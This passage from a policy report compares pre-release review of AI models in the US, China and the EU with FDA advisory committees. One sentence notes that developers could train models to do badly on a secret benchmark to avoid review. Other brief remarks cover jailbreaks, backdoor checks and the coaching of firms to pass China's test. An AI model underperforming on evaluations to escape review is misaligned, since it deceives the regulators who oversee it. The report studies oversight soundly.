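OpenAI might have agreed without that example, since it has government contracts to protect and had discussed the launch with officials in advance. Altman's statement is good evidence that the request changed the company's plans, but not that fear of export controls was the reason. We also don't know what finding, if any, the request was based on. The episode shows that the government could influence a release, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the government's testers could.

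The block on UK AISI's access to American models in September also seems to have been a request. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the US government's voluntary process temporarily restricted the UK's.

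### A framework without a public text

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

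By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy of the AI review framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), and a coalition of groups from the left and right was demanding its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the framework, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. A small developer could not easily have checked whether the rules applied to it.

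The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Attackers might use its contents, and developers could train their models to do badly on it to avoid review. But the executive order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. The government could publish the rules on how to submit a model, how long a review takes and how officials choose trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

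In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also told CAISI to halt its public model assessments while they implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

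The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

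These changes weaken the centre's independence. In April, the White House had already removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. As long as the centre's findings stay secret, outsiders cannot tell when the government bans a model that its own testers thought safe.

Congress may press for more openness. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of the September accord to discuss how to carry it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

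### Is it licensing?

People with different politics have called the new system licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order always amounted to an involuntary approval regime, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, concedes that no single step created such a regime, but argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it.

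The government's answer is in the text of the order, which lets developers choose whether to take part and authorises no licensing. Lutnick also withdrew the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. His announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 was less helpful to the government's position.

US practice still differs from a licensing law, which would make it illegal to release a model without permission. An American developer can release one without asking, and the government must then notice it, decide to act and find a legal basis. This difference matters much less to Anthropic or OpenAI than to a small company that officials are not watching, because the larger companies' next models will attract attention and their customers would be unhappy with another 18 days without service. TechTarget also questions whether participation is voluntary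 for companies that want government contracts.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to those two companies in June and July, since each needed officials' consent before it could offer its leading model to the general public. But both cases came before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it has worked since August. The system also depends on the legal claim that remote use of a model is an export, which a court may reject. If one did, the threat behind the government's requests would be much weaker.

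The critics also worry about favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies it was in conflict with. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

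Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the delay to GPT-5.6 as settling whether the government had singled out Anthropic. The delay does make it less likely that the government acted purely out of hostility to Anthropic. OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order with a 90-minute deadline, but timing could explain the difference. Officials could ask OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because it had not been released, but Fable 5 was already out.

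### How the decisions were made

Neither intervention followed a procedure that an outsider could have looked up beforehand. The table compares them with the executive order.

| | Executive order | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer submits a model | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | OpenAI's preview for officials |
| Time limit | 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None. It lasted 18 days | None announced. It lasted 13 days |
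| Stated reasons | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without technical details | The model's advanced capabilities |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | None in the letters. A customer sued | No formal decision to appeal against |
| Public record | The framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified | Private letters, known through the press and Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement and Altman's post |

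The procedure's main strength was its speed. Both interventions were shorter than the order's 30 days and the month that the French Conseil constitutionnel took to review the Olympics law. But the French judges published a reasoned decision at the end of their review.

The rules also make it easier to ban a model than to permit its export. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. No interagency review took place before the letter to Anthropic. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to export the model despite the ban, its application could have faced more scrutiny than the ban did.

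Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control once it has identified the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold.

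The government can reasonably reply that emergencies leave no time for hearings. If someone found a universal jailbreak for a model with hundreds of millions of users, officials would need to act within hours, which would justify giving their reasons after the ban. But by 30 June, Anthropic had blocked the technique that Amazon reported, so publishing the government's evaluation after that would have given attackers very little help.

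## Mandatory steps before release in China and the EU

Permission before release had been routine in China for three years when American officials improvised a form of it for two companies' models in 2026. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require companies to assess the security of certain services before offering them to the public. China still has no general AI law, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so these measures remain the main rules. The EU has a general AI law, but it lets developers release models without anyone's approval.

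### How a Chinese service gets registered

China's rules cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this means almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reviews these services.

According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for companies entering the Chinese market, a company needs a full national filing if it trained the model itself, altered someone else's model or runs an open-source model on its own servers. An app that only sends its users' questions to a model already on the national list needs a simpler registration with the CAC's local office instead.

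The pseudonymous author Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the full procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its own model. It prepares a self-assessment report, a user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
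2. It applies through the provincial office of the CAC and gives officials test accounts, so that they can question the model before launch.
3. The national CAC reviews the application.
4. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes more than once.
5. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to a public list and the company can launch it.

Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices ran their own tests, others said that the offices only forwarded the documents, and a few had heard that the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing. The lawyers agreed that the procedure kept changing.

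### The test questions

Companies prepare for the review using a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Not every part of it is formally binding, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for registering large models.

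The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to spreading pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright and privacy violations and, for services such as medical advice, serious inaccuracy.

Each company builds its own banks of questions and should update them at least once a month. The standard gives these minimum sizes and pass marks:

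| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90 per cent of answers safe in each check |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

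The main text requires the 90 per cent mark, while an appendix gives the other figures "for reference". Officials may well expect more than the minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, before the standard took effect, that the CAC wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes the article.

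The third question bank prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every difficult question. It covers subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to give acceptable answers about them. This is harder than blocking a list of keywords, although companies also need a list of at least 10,000.

### Registration or licence?

The Chinese term for the procedure means filing or registration, but two scholars whom Bit Wise cites disagree about whether the procedure involves more than that. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

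Sheehan's description fits the full filing better, since officials test the model and can keep it off the market. Huang and Qu's 2026 report on Apple's application, *Apple's AI tools get china approval*, also states that companies need government approval before releasing most generative AI services to the public. In the terms used earlier, the full filing is binding review. Zhang's description fits the simpler route for apps that use a filed model.

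The CAC can test a model without the developer's permission, which puts it in a much stronger position than METR or UK AISI. But its review is not independent. The CAC belongs to the state whose political requirements it enforces, and developers including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard for the test.

The number of national filings has grown every year. The table combines figures from Cui (2025), CGTN's *China's generative AI service users surpass 600 million* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

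| Period | New national filings | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

By the end of October 2026, local offices had also registered 955 apps that use a filed model.

These figures cannot show how often the CAC rejects a model, because it publishes only successful filings. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. A company that gives up after a year of trying would not appear in any statistics. The closest figure to a pass rate is an estimate by the news outlet 36kr in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of China's 305 models had registered. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have intended to launch them. If none of those 60 had registered, the share among the rest would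 be about 56 per cent, and some of the remaining developers may not have applied either.

There is also little evidence on waiting times. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site, gives three to six months for a full filing and two to three months for the simpler registration. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the Financial Times, reports that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described months of trial and error.

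Apple waited much longer. It submitted features of Apple Intelligence, its AI system for phones and computers, in early 2025 and got approval in July 2026. The Russian trade publication Sostav reports in *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае* that China suspended its review of the application in June 2025. The suspension suggests the delay was not only about whether the model could pass the test, but the reason isn't known.

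### What the review changes

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's. All three followed the official line on China's political system, even though the testers had set the accounts' location to New York.

Registration is only part of the reason Chinese chatbots filter their answers. Chinese internet companies censored their services long before they had chatbots, and a company that feared punishment would filter its chatbot's answers even if nobody tested them before launch. The months of trial and error in Hangzhou are better evidence of the review's own effect, because the company was changing its model to pass.

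Some of the changes may be superficial. 9to5Mac (2025), relaying another Wall Street Journal report, describes a small industry of agencies that coach companies for the test. In early 2024, about six months after the rules took effect, The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles* mentioned an experiment that had still gotten Chinese models to discuss sensitive topics.

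The review could also improve safety in less political ways, since the standard requires companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), get consent before training on personal data, and protect children who use the service. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. There seems to be no public before-and-after comparison to settle this.

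The list of 31 risks doesn't mention helping someone build a biological weapon, hacking, or a model escaping human control. Broader entries such as "endangering national security" could include some of this, but a company could write all 2,000 questions without testing for any of it. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* concluded in 2024 that controlling information was the government's top priority, and that developers had lighter pre-release duties for other risks. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its existing assessments to more severe dangers. The procedure would make this fairly easy, since officials already have access to the model before the public does, but they would need different tests and people qualified to run them.

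The review has had a clearer effect on when AI products launch and who can sell them to the Chinese public than on safety. Apple could not launch until it was on the list, and it spent nearly a year developing the features with Alibaba and Baidu before it applied. Most foreign models, including OpenAI's and Google's, are not officially available in China, though other rules also contribute to this, such as the requirement to process users' data inside the country.

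### What the EU requires before release

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Parliament and the Council added these rules after the Commission's impact assessment.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate each model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, which include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These risks are much closer to those METR and UK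 AISI test for than to those on the Chinese list.

Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can show that they do in another way.

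Signatories of the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes an exception if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough but could not appoint any.

The exception for safer models is sensible if the comparison is sound, but the developer makes the comparison, and outside evaluators might have caught a mistake in it. The exception for failed searches is realistic because there are few good evaluators, but it gives developers less reason to help the field grow. An evaluator might also turn down a job because the developer offers too little access or time, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the search was serious.

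None of this amounts to prior approval. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and puts the model on the market. It may release a model that an outside evaluator has advised against, although the evaluator's report could then be used as evidence against it in any later investigation.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

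The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers do not have to wait for a Commission evaluation before releasing a model.

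Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is also binding review, but it would normally take place after release. It resembles what the US government did to Anthropic in June, except that the EU's legislators gave the Commission this power explicitly and in advance.

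The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds. One went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The question about external evaluations somewhat strengthens the Code's commitment to them, because a signatory that skipped them now has to explain why to the AI Office, which can fine it.

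Mondaq calls the AI Office's requests for information legally binding. The first ones were nevertheless titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. He found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have used that time to prepare.

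etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. By early December no fine, restriction or recall of a general-purpose model under the Act was publicly known, so it was not yet clear how the Commission would act if the answers to its questions were unsatisfactory.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission has reasons to be careful. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law. If developers conclude that he can deter the Commission from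 acting, its new powers will do little to make them cautious before a release.

### Delay

Mandatory steps before release delay harmless services as well as dangerous ones. If each of the 1,245 services on China's national list waited three months, their combined wait was more than 300 years, though companies can use some of that time to improve their products. The steps also create work for officials. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models.

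The EU avoids most of this by concentrating on a small number of very capable models and letting developers launch them without a decision from the regulator. But a dangerous model can then stay on the market while officials work out what is wrong with it. The Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks after its powers began, and more than three months later they had not led to any publicly known order. An investigation into training data can take that long without much harm, but regulators can't wait that long to act on a model that helps people attack hospitals' computer systems.

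### Evasion

Some Chinese companies don't file their models. A national campaign targeted unfiled models in 2025, and by June platforms and AI services in Shanghai had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline under the local regulator's guidance, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. App stores must now check a service's compliance before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), so unfiled apps are harder to distribute. Regulators therefore also need to enforce pre-release requirements after release, or the companies that comply will be at a disadvantage.

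Companies can also lawfully avoid filing before release, for instance by launching abroad first or selling only to businesses. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be the largest gap. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, which doesn't obviously include a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Anyone who then runs the model as a public service in China would need to file, but the developer could publish a model with dangerous abilities before any official had tested it, and people outside China could use it without the CAC's involvement.

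Updates are another weak point. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026. Over a thousand services were on its list by then, and most had presumably changed more than the filings show. Officials seem to stay in touch with companies after launch, so they may hear of larger changes informally.

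In Europe, a developer can formally comply with the law while assessing its own models' risks too leniently. A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but its compliance may be harder to check.

### Mistakes in both directions

Any pass mark lets some bad models through and stops some good ones. Suppose a model answers safely 89 per cent of the time on questions like those in the Chinese bank, slightly below the 90 per cent standard. If people check its answers to 1,000 such questions drawn at random, it has about a 17 per cent chance of passing anyway. A model that answers safely 91 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of failing. If the worse model gets three attempts with fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once is over 40 per cent, even if the company changes nothing between attempts.

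More questions would reduce these errors, but the test would still measure an average, so a model could give 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 and pass. That rate may be tolerable for insults about people from another region, but even one usable answer on how to make a pathogen could be too many. This is why UK AISI looks for universal attacks.

A system that publishes only its approvals also tends to hide its mistakes. To expose a wrongful delay, a company would have to complain publicly about the CAC while still needing its approval. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, recommends deadlines, clear standards and a right of appeal for any American system of this kind. These measures would expose some wrongful refusals, but not wrongful approvals, which companies have no reason to appeal.

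A mistaken restriction by the Commission would be visible because customers would lose a service they were already using, as Anthropic's customers did for 18 days in June. If the Commission wrongly leaves a model alone, it can still correct the error when evidence of harm appears, unless the model's weights are public. In that case, it could order the developer to withdraw the model, but copies would remain on other people's computers.

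## Advisory committees in US drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine can be sold in the US, and it can first ask a committee of outside experts to vote on the application. The FDA is not legally bound by the vote. Because nearly all the votes and decisions are public, researchers have compared hundreds of them. Nobody can yet make this comparison for AI models, because few evaluators recommend for or against a release, and their recommendations are seldom public.

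### From application to decision

A company tests a new drug on patients in clinical trials and sends the results to the FDA, whose staff analyse them. The FDA now decides most applications without outside advice, but it can refer an application to a standing advisory committee for the relevant field, such as cancer. It typically does so when a trial had an unusual design or produced results that are hard to interpret.

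The FDA (2026) recruits doctors, researchers, statisticians and consumer representatives as committee members for terms of up to four years. It also adds temporary members who know the disease in question. These temporary members made up half of the participants in the 88 meetings examined by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

Experts on a disease have often worked for companies that make drugs for it. The FDA has granted many waivers to committee members with financial conflicts of interest, and *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) notes that Congress had recently relaxed the rules. In April 2025, however, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, restricted drug company employees' membership of the committees. A consultant quoted in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow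 restart'* (Manalac, 2026) called the aim admirable but thought the change might have deprived the committees of specialised knowledge.

Before a meeting, FDA staff publish their own assessment of the evidence. At the meeting, the company presents its case, members of the public can often speak, and the committee votes on a question the FDA has written. Members voted one after another until 2007, when the FDA began having them vote simultaneously. The share of unanimous votes then fell from about 45 per cent to 26 per cent, which suggests that some members had been following their colleagues.

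The FDA then approves the drug, rejects it or asks for more evidence.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on medical products. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of cases, and was stricter than the recommendation in three-quarters of those.

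*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than its advisory committees in 62 cases. Of these, 48 involved new products that the committee had supported, and the FDA later approved 29 of them. The FDA was more lenient in 21 cases, mostly about safety measures such as new warnings. Committees voted on safety measures at 27 meetings, and after 12 of them the FDA did not take the recommended action within a year.

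*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021. It treated the majority vote as the committee's recommendation and checked whether the FDA had acted in line with it by 30 November 2022. The FDA had done so after 262 of the 298 comparable votes, or 88 per cent. For new drugs, the study also checked whether the FDA had done so one year after the vote.

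| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved one year later | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85 per cent) | 142 of 147 (97 per cent) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12 per cent) | 20 of 60 (33 per cent) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious, probably in large part because they followed the drugs for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues found the FDA stricter. In the later study, 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs as of November 2022 were approvals after a negative vote. One year after the votes, however, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved eight that they opposed. It was therefore stricter in 73 per cent of disagreements, much as in the earlier study.

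Drugs approved after a negative vote were approved a median of 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days for those with a positive vote. A company can run another trial in that time, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA overruled the committee. But the FDA rarely asked the committee about the new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, six of which the committee had opposed the first time. The committee supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved them all.

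A count of drug approvals that followed negative committee votes does not show whether the FDA took the committees' advice. Committees advised the FDA to wait for further trial results before approving the cancer drug selinexor, and before approving a new use of another cancer drug, pembrolizumab. The FDA approved selinexor without waiting, but it waited for the pembrolizumab results before approving the new use. Both count as approvals after a negative vote.

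### Agreement without influence

The 88 per cent agreement rate is less impressive because the FDA would have agreed with the committees 71 per cent of the time if it had ignored their advice and approved every drug. Committees supported 147 of the 207 new drugs in the final comparison.

The gap between 97 per cent approval after a positive vote and 33 per cent after a negative one is more informative, but it could also arise if the votes had no influence on the FDA. The FDA and its advisers look at the same trials, and a drug that plainly works will tend to satisfy both. The committee also sees the FDA staff's assessment before it votes, so the FDA may partly influence its advisers. As with revised bills, the data do not show what the FDA would have decided without the vote.

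Daval and colleagues also mention the possibility that the FDA organises committees to favour the decision it wants. If it did this through its choice of temporary members, those members should agree with the FDA more often than permanent members do. The study of temporary members found that a majority of them voted in line with the FDA's later action at 87.5 per cent of meetings, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members. This difference could easily be due to chance.

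The agreement rate also depends on which applications the FDA refers to committees. If it mostly refers difficult ones, the rate understates how often the two sides would agree across all drugs, because it leaves out the easy applications on which everyone would have agreed. Difficult cases also leave more room for persuasion, but they provide little evidence about routine applications. The selection has also changed over time. More than half of newly approved drugs had gone before a committee in 2010, but only 6 per cent had in 2021.

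Cases in which the FDA had taken a position before the committee voted are more revealing. The FDA had twice rejected a melanoma drug made by Replimune, most recently in April 2026. Its staff still had concerns when a committee reviewed the drug in July, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*. The staff had called the submission "not interpretable". According to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*, the committee largely agreed with the staff about the data but voted 10–3 for approval, and the FDA approved the drug in August.

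The vote may well have been decisive. However, Makary and Vinay Prasad, who had overseen the earlier rejections, had left the agency that spring, and before the committee met, their successors had agreed to review the drug again. The new officials may have been ready to approve it anyway and welcomed outside support for reversing the rejections.

### Approval after a negative vote

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Daval and colleagues write that the fallout showed how overruling advisers without adequate justification could harm the FDA's reputation. The FDA handled a more recent disagreement with its advisers, over the breast cancer drug camizestrant, more carefully.

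AstraZeneca tested camizestrant on patients whose blood showed a mutation that makes tumours resistant to treatment. Some switched to the new drug as soon as the mutation appeared, instead of waiting for scans to show that the cancer was growing. Those who switched went longer without their disease worsening, but the trial was too small to establish whether they lived longer. On 30 April 2026 the committee voted 6–3 that the company had not shown a clinically meaningful benefit.

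The FDA asked for further analyses and postponed its decision, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. On 4 September the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early or indirect measure of benefit. It said nobody had yet confirmed that switching early produced a clinically meaningful benefit, and required AstraZeneca to run more studies.

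A statistical study would count this as a disagreement, but the FDA shared the committee's main doubt and attached a condition that addressed it. The committee was not solely responsible for the condition, because the FDA had questioned the trial's design before the vote. The evidence could also reasonably be read in the drug's favor. The committee's acting chair voted for the drug, and in May the European Union's equivalent committee recommended it.

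### A committee that nobody convenes

The FDA can avoid unwelcome advice by not convening a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and after July 2025 it held none on a specific drug for nine months. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said of meetings on specific drugs, "I don't think they're needed". BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that he considered them redundant and a lot of work for companies and the FDA.

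Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* quotes a senior FDA official's harsher complaints that companies curated the public speakers and that some committee members neither prepared properly nor understood the issues. These are reasonable criticisms of how meetings work, but they could also justify better preparation and stricter rules on speakers. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told Manalac that a committee's transcript is often the public record people turn to when they think the FDA has made a mistake.

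The same BioSpace report cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies that the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases in 2025, compared with 16 per cent of cases from 2020 to 2024. This is weak evidence of a change, because if the underlying rate were still 16 per cent, three or more disagreements in seven would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is much better evidence that the leadership had lost interest in advice.

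Meetings on specific drugs resumed in April 2026 and continued after Makary left in May. In June a committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In September the FDA began recruiting new members nationwide. But the revival depends on the agency's leaders, and Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner was about to become the third person to run the FDA in 2026.

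Holding more advisory committee meetings does not guarantee better advice. In July, an FDA panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes the vote as a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

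### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug regulators have established measures of success, such as how long patients live or go without their disease worsening, but they still argue about which to use. The camizestrant committee kept returning to survival, and at another meeting in July 2026 the FDA and the company Capricor disagreed about which outcome and statistical plan the committee should consider. These disputes were about measurements taken from real patients, whereas evaluators of AI models often cannot agree on whether a test measures the danger at all.

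The bigger difference is that an FDA committee advises a regulator, which must make a decision and does not profit from selling the drug, while Apollo Research and METR mostly advise the developer, which profits from releasing the model. A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its committees is therefore a poor guide to how AI companies will respond to a warning.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites drug trials to show that some industries don't leave companies to evaluate their own risks. Drug companies conduct the trials themselves, but the FDA sets the framework, examines the results and can refuse approval. AI developers already run tests, but most countries lack the rest of this system. Hatheway proposes a network of university and nonprofit institutes that would test models and publish the results. Such a network could advise, as the FDA's advisory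 committees do, but refusing a release would require a government to create a regulator with that power.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by prohibiting developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and supplied the information requested. As introduced, the bill does not seem to require models to pass the tests. A cooperative developer might therefore still be free to release a model with bad results, whereas a drug company whose trial had bad results would not get approval, even if it had run the trial perfectly.

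*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closer to giving regulators the FDA's power, since they could eventually refuse to authorise a release, but it draws mainly on nuclear safety. Before training a model, a developer might have to submit a structured argument that the training would be acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do for their plants. Outside assessors could comment on the argument, and regulators might eventually have to approve the training. Governments could enforce the rules by limiting access to advanced chips. Reviewing training in advance would cover damage done before release, but the regulator would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, without the kind of test results that drug decisions depend on.

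Conditional approval would be harder to apply to AI models. The FDA could let patients use camizestrant while AstraZeneca gathered more evidence, because it can later withdraw approval and stop most use of the drug. A regulator could do the same for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

Public meetings would be easier to adopt for AI, because they don't require a power to refuse approval. By law, FDA committees meet in public, and their meetings sometimes reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. An AI committee could publish its vote and its members' reasons but discuss attack methods in private. The FDA has also held closed meetings, but they made up only two of the 409 that Daval and colleagues examined.

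## How the bodies are designed and where the cases differ

These tables compare the main cases described so far, starting with what each reviewer had to work with.

| Case | Who starts the assessment | Access | Time allowed | Who pays and appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
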